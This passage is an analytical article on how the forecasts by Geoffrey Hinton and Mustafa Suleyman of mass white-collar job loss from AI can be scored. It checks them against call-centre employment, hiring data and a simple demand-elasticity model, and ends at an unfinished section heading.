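# Predictions of mass white-collar job loss from AI by Geoffrey Hinton and Mustafa Suleyman, and how such forecasts have fared

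## What a forecast of AI job loss claims and how it can be checked

Geoffrey Hinton and Mustafa Suleyman have both forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over much of white-collar work, the office and professional work that people do mostly at a computer. In June 2025 Hinton said that AI would replace everybody in "mundane intellectual labor", and in November he spoke of "massive unemployment". In February 2026 Suleyman said that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months.

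Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a pioneer of neural networks, which underlie current AI systems. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and, according to the Toronto broadcaster CP24 (2025), left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. Suleyman is the chief executive of Microsoft AI, which operates Copilot, one of the most widely used AI tools for office work according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He is therefore forecasting the success of a kind of product his employer sells.

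### Four claims that reports run together

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as drafting a contract clause. A job is a paid position that combines many tasks with responsibility for the result. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* calls reading a scan a task and radiology a job. Radiologists also check a scan against the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, tell others the result and sign the report.

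Between an AI system that can draft a clause and a paralegal who is out of work lie four separate claims:

- Capability: an AI system can do the task to an acceptable standard.
- Adoption: firms use the system for that task in their ordinary work.
- Labour demand: firms that use it need fewer people.
- Joblessness: the people whom firms no longer need cannot find other work.

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, while an employment forecast is a prediction of how many people will have work, or of the unemployment rate, by a given date. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because something can intervene at each step between AI gaining an ability and people losing jobs.

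Adoption costs money and time even when the software works. Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in a conversation with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, that adoption lags behind technical capability and that the fixed costs of putting AI to work favour large firms. A law firm with three partners may have to do nearly as much setup and checking as one with three hundred, but it has far fewer contracts over which to spread the cost. The computer scientist Narayanan (2026) goes further in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

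At the capability step, economists measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Readers often mistake it for a measure of job loss. An exposure of 60 percent for paralegals would mean that AI could help with 60 percent of what they do. That figure would not be enough to predict how many law firms will buy the software, or whether those firms will then take on more cases or employ fewer paralegals. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages, and argues that nobody can infer the net effect on jobs from a machine's productivity alone.

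News reports often turn forecasts about tasks into forecasts about jobs. Suleyman had spoken of tasks, but Fortune's (2026) account of the interview attributed to him a timeline of 18 months until law and business graduates "are out of luck". When the host of the Decoder podcast put a similar reading to him in June 2026, in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman objected that he had said tasks and that this "does not mean jobs". The distinction is real, and his original sentence supports him. It also makes the forecast much narrower, since a normal job market in 2027 would not count against him on his own reading.

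Evidence that AI will eliminate jobs is not enough to show that it will raise unemployment, because people who lose one job often find another. *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026) separates gross disruption, meaning large and sometimes rapid shifts in which roles and industries employ people, from the net effect on employment. Berger, a labour economist, expects a lot of disruption, with falling wages and costly moves for some workers, but is reasonably confident that it will not lead to lasting mass unemployment. A paralegal who retrains and ends up in a worse-paid job, for example, is worse off but is not counted as unemployed.

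### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

Resolving a forecast means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether it came true. The rule needs an event, the population it applies to, a threshold that separates yes from no, and a date. The forecast's horizon is the time from the day the person spoke to that date. News sites republish old interviews, which can make a forecast look more recent than it is. Fortune has run at least two versions of its story on Hinton's November 2025 remarks, and a reader who counts from the later one will measure the horizon from the wrong date.

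A forecast can be checked without a probability, but including one makes scoring much more informative because it distinguishes a guess from a firm conviction. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that never happened scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60 percent scores 0.36.

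| What a forecast needs | Hinton, June 2025 | Suleyman, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI replaces people | AI fully automates tasks |
| Population | People in "mundane intellectual labor", with paralegals and call centre workers as examples | People who work at a computer, with lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples |
| Threshold | "Everybody", or one person with an AI assistant doing the work of ten | "Most" tasks, with no unit of measurement |
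| Date | None | Between February and August 2027 |
| Probability | None | None |

The main thing missing from Hinton's forecast is a date. In the same June 2025 interview, he called joblessness "a fairly urgent short-term threat" and said that paralegals would not be needed for very long, but he didn't say when either forecast could be checked. In December 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) quoted him as saying of the world ten years out, "We have no idea what's going to happen". He was candid about the uncertainty, but without a deadline, no number of years without mass unemployment can prove his forecast wrong.

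His November 2025 remark, in a public discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders, comes closer to giving a probability. Fortune quotes him as saying that massive unemployment "seems very likely to a large number of people", which is partly a report of what others believe. The remark still gives no date and no figure for "massive". One possible threshold is Berger's definition of persistent mass unemployment as something on the scale of 2009 to 2013 or worse, but for longer. The US unemployment rate in those years was between roughly 7 and 10 percent. With that definition and an end date, official statistics could show whether the forecast was right.

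Hinton has also made a forecast for a specific year. He said on CNN on 28 December 2025 that 2026 would bring AI with "the capabilities to replace many, many jobs" (Ma, 2025). This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, so the 2026 unemployment rate cannot confirm or refute it, but tests of AI on professional work can provide some evidence.

Suleyman's forecast has a date, which has not arrived as of December 2026. The forecast is less clear about what must happen by then and how much of it would count. He spoke first of "human-level performance" on professional tasks, which is a matter of capability, and then of tasks that AI will have "fully automated", which most people would take to mean that firms have handed the work over. An AI system that could do an accountant's reconciliations, but which few accountants used for them, would meet the first description but not the second.

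"Most" has a similar problem. Suppose an accountant has twenty regular tasks and AI can do twelve of them, but those twelve take up only 30 percent of the working week. AI can then do most of the tasks by count but well under half by time. Anyone scoring the forecast in August 2027 would have to decide beforehand which tasks to include, whether to weight them by hours, and how much human checking "fully automated" permits.

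### From tasks to jobs: a simple formula

If a forecast about tasks comes true, the number of jobs lost depends largely on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper. Economists measure this response with demand elasticity, written e here. If e is 0, people buy the same amount at any price. If e is 1, halving the price doubles the amount they buy, so their total spending stays the same. More generally, when the price falls to a fraction p of its old level, the amount they buy is multiplied by p^(−e).

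If a product's only cost is labour and AI takes over a share s of that labour for free, four steps link this change to employment.

1. Each unit of the product now needs only 1 − s of the labour it needed before.
2. Labour is the whole cost, so the cost of a unit also falls to 1 − s of its old level, and the price falls with it.
3. At the lower price, customers buy (1 − s)^(−e) times as much.
4. Employment is the number of units times the labour in each, so it changes by the factor (1 − s)^(−e) × (1 − s), which equals (1 − s)^(1 − e).

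If AI takes over half the labour, s = 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by 41 percent, which is not enough to offset the halving of labour per unit, and employment falls to 0.71 of its old level. With an elasticity of 1, sales double and employment does not change. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 2.83 times their old level and employment rises to 1.41 times its old level. The table also gives the employment factor for larger shares.

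| Share of labour that AI takes over | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 |

In this model, whether employment rises or falls depends only on whether e is above or below 1. A larger share makes the rise or fall bigger.

Hinton reasons in much the same way, without using the formula. In the June 2025 interview, transcribed by Singju Post, he describes a niece who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five with a chatbot, so he concludes that the service needs a fifth as many people to do her job. In the formula, s = 0.8 and e = 0, which gives 0.2. An elasticity of zero is reasonable for this task, since patients do not complain more just because replies take less time to write.

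He then makes an exception for health care, which he calls "much more elastic". If doctors became five times as efficient, he says, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price. Spending would stay constant while the quantity of care rose fivefold, so the elasticity would be exactly 1 and the number of doctors would not change. Hinton's case for mass job loss therefore depends on his next remark, that most jobs are not like that. This is a claim about demand, and he offers no measurements for it. Someone could accept everything he says about the technology and still expect far fewer losses if they thought demand for legal advice, software or accounting would grow a good deal as prices fell. The economist James Bessen argued in 2018 that demand affects how AI changes employment in this way, as *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes.

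The formula depends on strong assumptions, and several of them flatter the outlook for jobs.

- Labour is the whole cost. If it is only half, automating half the labour cuts the price by a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls to 0.77 of its old level instead of rising to 1.41, and e has to reach about 2.4 before jobs hold steady.
- AI costs nothing. Any fee for the software eats into the price cut.
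- Firms pass the whole saving on to customers. If they keep it as profit, the price does not move, sales do not grow, and employment falls to 1 − s whatever the elasticity.
- Elasticity stays the same however far the price falls. In practice people eventually have enough of most things.
- Some human labour remains in every unit. If AI takes over all of it, so that s = 1, the price in the model drops to zero and the formula breaks down. Demand in the real world is finite, so no jobs would remain in making that product.

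The model's other simplifications could push the result either way. It leaves out bottlenecks in the remaining work and new kinds of work that may appear, and it holds incomes fixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that as households grow richer, they may not want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care, so rising incomes can support jobs in one sector while another shrinks. The formula also covers only a single product, so it can help estimate labour demand in one industry but not overall unemployment. Customers who save money on accountants will spend some of it elsewhere, which also supports jobs.

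### What the unemployment rate can miss

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. The labour force is everyone who is working or looking for work, so the rate leaves out someone who has stopped looking or has gone back to university because no firm was hiring. A law graduate who works in a shop counts as employed.

Job loss can therefore continue for years without much effect on the unemployment rate. Suppose a firm has 100 office staff, and a tenth of them leave each year to retire or work elsewhere. If the firm adopts AI and stops replacing them, it will have 73 staff after three years without having dismissed anyone. The 30 people it would have hired to keep its staff at 100 lose out, and most of them will never know it. Only those who have no other job and are still looking for one raise the unemployment rate.

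Something like this may be under way in the United States. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US, compares white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) put the shortfall at 1.5 million jobs, about 4.5 percent of the 33.4 million that the older trend would have produced. "They're not being hired in the first place", the researchers wrote of the missing workers. The US labour force is roughly 170 million, so even if all 1.5 million were looking for work and had none, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher.

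The shortfall is not a count of jobs lost to AI, because the researchers also name higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. Its size also depends on the assumption that the 2005 to 2019 trend would otherwise have continued. Hiring is slow in general, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects a "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year.

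The unemployment rate can also make a false forecast of mass unemployment from AI look right. Berger expects recessions and the business cycle to remain the main influence on total unemployment, and a recession in 2027 would raise the rate whether or not AI had replaced any workers. To test the forecast, economists would have to check whether employment fell further in the occupations and firms that had adopted AI than in similar ones that had not.

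## Hinton's forecast that AI will replace routine intellectual work

In interviews and talks between June 2025 and November 2026, Hinton consistently predicted that AI would take over routine thinking and that most people who do it for a living would lose their jobs. His dates and his confidence varied much more. He had already said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts that advice with a current shortage of imaging staff in the San Francisco Bay Area.

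### What he said and when

Hinton gave his fullest statement of the forecast on the podcast The Diary of a CEO on 16 June 2025. According to *AI Is Going to 'Replace Everybody' in Several Fields* (Shibu, 2025), he expected one person with an AI assistant to do the work of ten. He said he would be "terrified" to have a call centre job, and he recommended plumbing because he thought AI would take a long time to match people at physical work.

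In September 2025 Hinton told the Financial Times that rich people would use AI to replace workers, causing "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits". He blamed the capitalist system, not the technology. Fortune ran its story on the interview on 6 September 2025 and again on 12 January 2026; the later version is Ma (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*. Hinton also told the Financial Times that the usual account of why he left Google, which CP24 repeats, is wrong. He said he left because he was 75 and ready to retire, and that since he was leaving anyway he could talk about the risks.

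On 31 October 2025 an interviewer on Bloomberg's Wall Street Week asked Hinton whether the money going into AI could pay off without destroying jobs. He believed it could not, as Ma (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech giants can't profit from their astronomical investments*. In November, speaking with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, he acknowledged that AI would create some jobs, but far fewer than it eliminated. News stories place his remarks beside larger figures that are not his. Fore, for instance, also mentions an estimate that automation could displace nearly 100 million US jobs. That figure comes from a report by Sanders, who drew partly on estimates generated by ChatGPT.

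Hinton's only forecast for a particular year was about AI's abilities in 2026. He made it in the CNN interview of 28 December 2025, where he also said that AI could already replace jobs in call centres. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025) reports his forecast that in a few years AI will do software projects that now take a month of labour, and that such projects will then need very few people. That winter he wrote in Time magazine that AI would "likely replace most jobs" involving mundane intellectual work, as quoted in *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning* (Baab, 2025). This is a much weaker claim than his June forecast about "everybody".

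In autumn 2026 Hinton spoke mainly about the danger of losing control of AI and less about jobs. He discussed jobs on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions on 6 October. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the conversation, AI will start with well-defined computer tasks such as junior programming and data analysis. The account mixes Hinton's views with its compiler's commentary, so it is weak evidence for what he said. According to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing*, he told the Guardian in early November that AI could create "a huge gap between rich and poor" and that society risked "being torn apart", but neither phrase includes a number or a date.

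| Date | Occasion | Horizon for jobs | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | The Diary of a CEO | "Short-term", no year | Spares health care, very skilled people and, for a long time, physical work |
| September 2025 | Financial Times | None | Nobody knows what will happen |
| October 2025 | Bloomberg | None | Unclear to him whether AI will create jobs as earlier technologies did |
| November 2025 | Talk with Sanders | None | Some new jobs; no idea about ten years out |
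| December 2025 | Time | None | "Likely", "most" |
| December 2025 | CNN | 2026 for AI's abilities, "a few years" for software engineering | "I think" |
| November 2026 | Guardian | None | AI "could" widen the gap between rich and poor |

At Georgetown, Hinton compared predicting the future of AI to driving in fog, when the road is clear at 100 yards and invisible at 200. He said people can see a year or two ahead. If mass unemployment comes within that time, signs should appear by the end of 2027. If it comes later, his forecast is a guess by his own account. In the Financial Times he went further and said that people who tell others what is going to happen are "just being silly", although he had said in the same interview that AI was going to create massive unemployment.

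"All of his predictions have been wrong", Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. Huang was objecting to warnings of doom, which he called "hurtful" according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, and above all to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he was pointing to a risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. That is a fair defence of a probability, but it does not apply to his remarks on jobs, most of which are plain statements about what AI will do.

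### How the argument works

Hinton argues that if one person with AI can do the work of ten, an employer with a fixed amount of work needs a tenth of the staff. His niece's letters for the health service are a real example, but the ratio there was five to one, and only for one task. He expects ten to one across whole occupations. Even at that ratio, one worker in ten would keep a job, so the forecast is less absolute than "replace everybody" suggests.

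Whether the other nine workers lose their jobs depends on demand. If one worker can do the work of ten, customers would have to buy ten times as much for employment to hold steady. Hinton thinks health care could absorb that much growth because patients always want more of it "if there's no cost to it", as Burleigh (2025) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says this sector will be safe*. Patients with insurance or a public health service pay little for each visit, but insurers and governments pay the rest and can cap it, so health care jobs are safe only as far as they let spending rise with demand.

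Hinton expects software engineering to lose jobs. Clara Shih disagrees. She ran AI at Salesforce and then a group at Meta that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for other businesses. In Platformer's *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, she forecasts more software engineers than even the most optimistic current predictions, partly because she expects engineers to take over work in law, marketing and accounting. She accepts that AI can write code, and she is not optimistic about office jobs in general. But she thinks cheaper software will lead people to want far more of it, while Hinton thinks most fields will not see that kind of growth.

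Hinton argues that AI differs from earlier technologies, which created jobs as well as destroying them. He asks what new jobs AI will create if it can do all routine thinking, since it could also do any new routine office job. This is a strong argument if AI really can do all such work, but a system that does most of it would still leave some for people. Hinton has since softened his position, conceding that there will be some new jobs.

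Hinton expects people to keep doing physical work for a long time, so some of those who lose office jobs could move into it instead of becoming unemployed. That could push down wages for physical work, which would make "most people poorer", as he told the Financial Times.

According to Ma, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together expected to raise capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion in the next fiscal year. Hinton's next argument is that, although companies can charge for chatbots, the big money is in selling businesses something cheaper than their workers.

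As a rough estimate, suppose a business pays $40,000 a year for software that replaces a worker who costs it $80,000. The sellers would have to replace 10.5 million workers to bring in $420 billion a year in revenue, before paying for electricity or staff. That is about 6 percent of the US labour force, although the sellers have customers all over the world. Losing that many jobs would be a severe shock, but far short of the end of mundane intellectual labour.

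The argument's weakness is that it describes what investors need, and investors can be wrong. Fore cites estimates by the bank HSBC that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will stay unprofitable until 2030 or later and could need over $207 billion to keep growing. AI companies can also earn money without job losses if customers buy software to help their existing staff produce more. Ma mentions a New York Fed survey in which companies using AI were much more likely to retrain employees than to dismiss them, though more layoffs were expected.

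Hinton also said on CNN that about every seven months AI becomes able to complete tasks twice as long as before, measured by the time a person would need. Baab reports this as AI doing the same tasks in half the time, which is a different claim, because a system that gets faster at hour-long tasks may still be unable to do a week-long one.

If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 3.3-fold in a year. How soon AI can do a month-long project, which is about 168 hours of work, depends on the starting point.

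| Longest task AI could do at the end of 2025 | Doublings needed to reach 168 hours | Months needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 52 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 hours | 5.4 | 38 | Early 2029 |
| 8 hours | 4.4 | 31 | Mid-2028 |

Hinton's "few years" is therefore consistent with his doubling rate, but his forecast of "very few people" is less secure. Task length means little without a success rate, since a system that finishes half of its month-long projects still needs someone who can tell which ones succeeded. Completing projects is also only part of a software engineer's job, which includes deciding which projects are worth doing and answering for them when they fail.

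### Call centres as a test

Call centres are the example Hinton uses most, and the one where he claims AI can already do the work. They are a good test of his forecast because much of the work is short exchanges in text or speech, and companies have been keen to automate it.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (6 October 2026) that worldwide call center headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall is the steepest.

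The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Because timing alone would prove little, Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two followed similar trends before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Since then, call centres there have stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, but causes specific to call centres, such as customers preferring to use an app, remain possible.

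The workforce fell 5.3 percent in about two and a half years, or roughly 2 percent a year. At that pace it would take some thirty years to halve. If one person were already doing the work of ten on the same number of calls, 90 percent of the jobs would be gone. The decline was gradual up to mid-2026, but the falls are getting steeper, so the pace so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

Revelio also traced where people go when they leave call centres in middle-income countries. Only 10.8 percent of those who move reach technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product), or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half move to other office, sales or customer service work, where the pay is usually lower. The figures cover only people who moved to another job, so they do not show how many found none. Still, they fit Hinton's remark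 about people getting poorer better than his forecast of massive unemployment. Women and young people may be among those hurt, because entry-level office jobs in poorer countries have been a way into secure work for them, according to an International Labour Organization paper that Revelio cites.

In the Philippines, by contrast, one of the world's largest outsourced support industries has grown. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and took in US$40 billion. Its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers that year, by their association's count. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) gives the association's total as 1.68 million full-time staff, up 4 percent. Sellers's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it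 hasn't* (2026) contrasts this growth with the forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that customer support jobs would be "totally gone".

The Philippine and global figures can both be right. The association's count covers more than call centres, because its members also do back-office processing, and it has an interest in sounding confident. But part of the explanation may be that support work is moving between countries. Fortune (2026), in a May article on the growth of offshore call centres, quotes the University of Virginia economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that AI makes labour easier to trade across borders because it makes language easier to trade. The article also cites an earlier case in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. On this account, AI helps a company in Ohio close its call centre and hire in Manila, so the Ohio worker loses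 a job that has moved abroad.

Low labour costs may also help explain the growth. The Philippine industry's revenue is about $21,000 per worker, roughly what a client pays for a year of one person's work. An AI system that easily undercuts an American call centre may have a much smaller price advantage there, once the client has paid to set it up and check its work. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, gave Fortune a simpler explanation, that the technology may not be good enough yet. The growth may not last. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation starting to take over tasks from outsourced staff in both countries.

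Some firms have gone much further than the global average. Salesforce cut its support staff from around 9,000 to 5,000 with the help of its AI agents, according to its chief executive, Marc Benioff, whose figures Platformer repeats. If the amount of work stayed the same, each remaining person now does the work of 1.8 people, well short of the ten in Hinton's forecast. Salesforce sells these AI agents, so it has an interest in promoting them, and the totals do not show how many of the 4,000 left the company and how many changed roles.

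Shih, who led the launch of that product, is a more useful witness because her account contradicts her earlier hopes. She had believed that AI would handle rote questions, leaving support staff free to solve harder problems and build relationships with customers. She now says that this has been a little true but has "primarily not been true". Other firms are planning cuts. The call centre operator TP wants to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could lower support costs by 25 to 50 percent, as Revelio Labs notes. These are targets, and even halving costs would again fall far short of a ten-to-one reduction.

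Hinton was right that call centres were vulnerable. Worldwide call centre employment was already falling when he said so, and it has kept falling. He was wrong if he meant that AI could already do the whole job at a price and quality most employers would accept, since most still employ people to do it.

### His forecast for 2026

For Hinton's CNN forecast to come true, AI had to become good enough in 2026 that employers could manage with far fewer people in many occupations besides call centre work, whether or not they dismissed anyone. Hinton described replacement as one person with an AI assistant doing the work of ten, so AI did not have to do any job alone.

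Some recent changes at technology companies fit that description. According to Shih's account in Platformer, product development at Meta had needed user researchers, designers, product managers and three kinds of engineer. With AI agents, one or two people could think of a product, build a prototype and test it, and a much smaller team than before then finished it. She saw this in autumn 2025, shortly before Hinton spoke, and it led her to take down advertisements for entry-level jobs. In 2026, Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the start-up Wabi, said she no longer hired junior engineers, and Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, said his firm had begun to replace large software contracts with programs it wrote itself.

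Meta had a larger plan to cut as much as 60 percent of its staff in 2026 because of savings from AI, according to a Reuters report that Platformer describes. The plan fell apart, partly because AI agents did not perform well enough. In Shih's account, experts reviewed the final output. AI had become able to do most of the steps in a piece of office work, but companies found that they still needed people for the rest.

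Hinton's forecast was right about software and product development, by his definition of replacement. The evidence is much thinner for other occupations, and because he never put a number on "many, many jobs", nobody can say how many more AI would have to replace for the forecast to be right. Employers did not use the new abilities to make mass dismissals during the year. Irwin and Brown suggest that the effect may be showing up in slower hiring, which his forecast did not mention.

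Hinton's own work in 2026 is a small example of AI doing the routine part of intellectual work and leaving the rest to a person. Huxiu recounts that he gave one of OpenAI's GPT models a thirty-year-old idea of his for an algorithm. The model designed the experiment, ran the code and returned results in minutes, work that would once have taken a week. Hinton still had to choose the question and judge what the results meant, but a research assistant who would have done the coding has lost a week of work.

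## Suleyman's forecast that most office tasks will be automated within 18 months

Suleyman, unlike Hinton, set a deadline. In a video interview with Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, released on Wednesday, 11 February 2026 (ARY News, *Microsoft AI chief predicts end of white-collar work in 18 months*, 2026), he said he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would have "fully automated" most of the tasks in white-collar work done at a computer, and gave lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff as examples.

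Counted from publication on 11 February 2026, the 18 months end on 11 August 2027. Suleyman gave a time frame only for full automation. He did not say when AI would reach human level on "most, if not all" tasks, but he linked the two sentences with "so", which suggests that he had the same period in mind.

Suleyman made the forecast while answering a question about "artificial capable intelligence", his term for a stage between large language models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft’s AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job* gives this context, which most reports left out. According to TechSpot, he also spoke of "professional-grade AGI" and the large share of the business market that Microsoft hoped to win with it. He expected that designing an AI to suit any institution would become as easy as making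 a podcast. The forecast was therefore part of a description of what Microsoft plans to sell.

### How "most of those tasks" became "every white-collar job"

The Financial Times closely followed what Suleyman had said. In a social media post that TechSpot reproduces, the paper wrote that AI would automate "most of the tasks" that accountants, lawyers and other professionals now do.

Other outlets turned "most" into "all", "tasks" into "jobs", or both. Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, has "all white-collar work" in its headline. Tom's Hardware used "every white-collar job" in the headline of an article that quotes him correctly, and TechSpot kept "most" but wrote that AI would replace jobs. TweakTown's *Microsoft's AI boss says AI could replace all white-collar jobs* refers to all white-collar jobs in the headline, all "white-collar job tasks" in the opening line, and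 most white-collar jobs in the summary.

ARY News reported that AI would automate "most, if not all" white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. The "all" probably comes from Suleyman's remark about human-level performance, for which he gave no date. ARY News combined that remark with his 12-to-18-month forecast, which covered only most tasks.

Automating most office tasks could leave far more work for people than automating all of them. Suppose a law firm employs 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, and AI takes over 51 percent of those 4,000 hours. The firm still has enough work for 49 people, even if it takes on no new clients. If AI takes over all the work, the firm needs none of them.

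The forecast was in the news again in May 2026. On 22 May, Michael Davis, a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, complained in UTS (2026) that it was "getting another run" in the business press. By then the deadline was 9 to 15 months away. A few days earlier, the OECD had listed the forecast in its database of AI incidents and hazards as *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary applies the 12 to 18 months to human-level performance and does not mention full automation. Counting 18 months from the May reports would put the deadline in November 2027, three months too late.

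### His slower timetable of late 2025

Three months before the Financial Times interview, Suleyman had given a much longer timeline. On the podcast Silicon Valley Girl, he said that human-level performance at most tasks, though not at all knowledge tasks, "feels quite likely in the next five years" (The Singju Post, *The Next 10 Years Will Change Humanity Forever*, transcript dated 14 November 2025). He thought that AI models already beat people at summarising, translating, transcribing and writing documents, but were only "taking steps towards" being as good as a project manager or a marketing person, two of the four occupations he would name in February.

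The two forecasts are compatible, since anything that happens within 18 months also happens within five years. But someone who expected AI to match project managers by mid-2027 would not naturally say "five years", so either Suleyman became much more confident over the winter or he was speaking loosely on one of the two occasions.

He was also cautious with Bloomberg in December 2025. He thought machines would inevitably be better than people at most work "over the next 20 or 30 years", and added that this might come much sooner. This forecast covers physical work too, so it is naturally slower than one about office tasks. His remarks about shopping are more relevant. Microsoft was testing a feature that lets its Copilot assistant buy things on the web, and Suleyman admitted that it could buy the wrong thing. He expected it to work within six or 12 months, or 18 at worst. Two months later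 he gave AI about the same time to automate most of what lawyers and accountants do.

Suleyman's forecast about employment has a much longer horizon. On the podcast he called AI models "labor replacing technologies" and said that by 2050 there would certainly be "significant structural disemployment", a shortage of work that does not end when a recession does. He expected a large part of the population to struggle to compete with AI, and thought governments would have to choose between measures such as a shorter working week and higher taxes on capital. He told Bloomberg that a universal basic income was "inevitable and very desirable". He therefore agrees with Hinton about where AI is heading, but Hinton gives no date for mass unemployment, while Suleyman expects it to be plain to see by 2050 at the latest.

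### Why he expects steady progress

Suleyman's main argument is that AI models improve predictably as their developers use more computation to train them. On Decoder in June 2026 he described the relationship as "log-linear", which means that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same number of points to a model's test score. In symbols, where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants that differ from test to test:

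score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

If b is 10 and a model scores 50 points, ten times as much computation raises its score to 60, a hundred times as much to 70, and a thousand times as much to 80. Each 10-point gain takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

Suleyman's evidence is that, over 15 years, developers have increased the computation behind what he calls the same general-purpose design a trillionfold, and that the design has worked for sound, images, text and code. A trillionfold increase is 12 tenfold increases, or one every 15 months on average. At that rate, there would be time for 0.8 to 1.2 more in the 12 to 18 months after February 2026. His forecast therefore implies that about one more tenfold increase, along with any gains from better data and training methods, would be enough for AI to take over most office tasks. That could happen if AI was already close in February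 2026 or if b is large for office work. He gave no estimate of either.

Suleyman has since given figures that imply a slower pace. At a Fortune conference on 7 December 2026, he said there had been three or four "orders of magnitude of improvement" since 2020, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*. If he meant computation, that is a tenfold increase every 18 to 24 months, which leaves time for only half to one such increase before the deadline of his February forecast. He also said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computation were already "baked into the system". That is three more tenfold increases, which would take until about September 2030 at 15 months each, or until the end of 2032 at 24 months each. His argument is a good reason to expect AI to keep improving into the 2030s, but it does not support 2027 in particular as the date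 by which most office tasks will be automated.

MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports research that also found AI improving gradually at many workplace tasks at once, which gives companies and workers time to prepare. This supports the "linear" part of Suleyman's claim, but it does not show how close AI already is to the level employers need.

The other part of his argument is that software went first and other office work will follow. He told the Financial Times that engineers were already using "AI-assisted coding for the vast majority of their code production", according to The Decoder, a news site unrelated to the podcast. By June he believed that AI had matched people on many coding tasks within the previous six months. Angelo mentions a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, in which software developers took 20 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI.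 The study measured developers' speed, while Suleyman was talking about model quality, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, if both are roughly right, coding changed very quickly, which is the best evidence that other work could too.

However, Suleyman described AI as assisting people even in coding, the field he used as his model. He forecast full automation for lawyers and accountants, whose fields had started later. For that to happen, those fields would have to overtake coding within 18 months.

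### Whether AI can learn legal work as it learned to code

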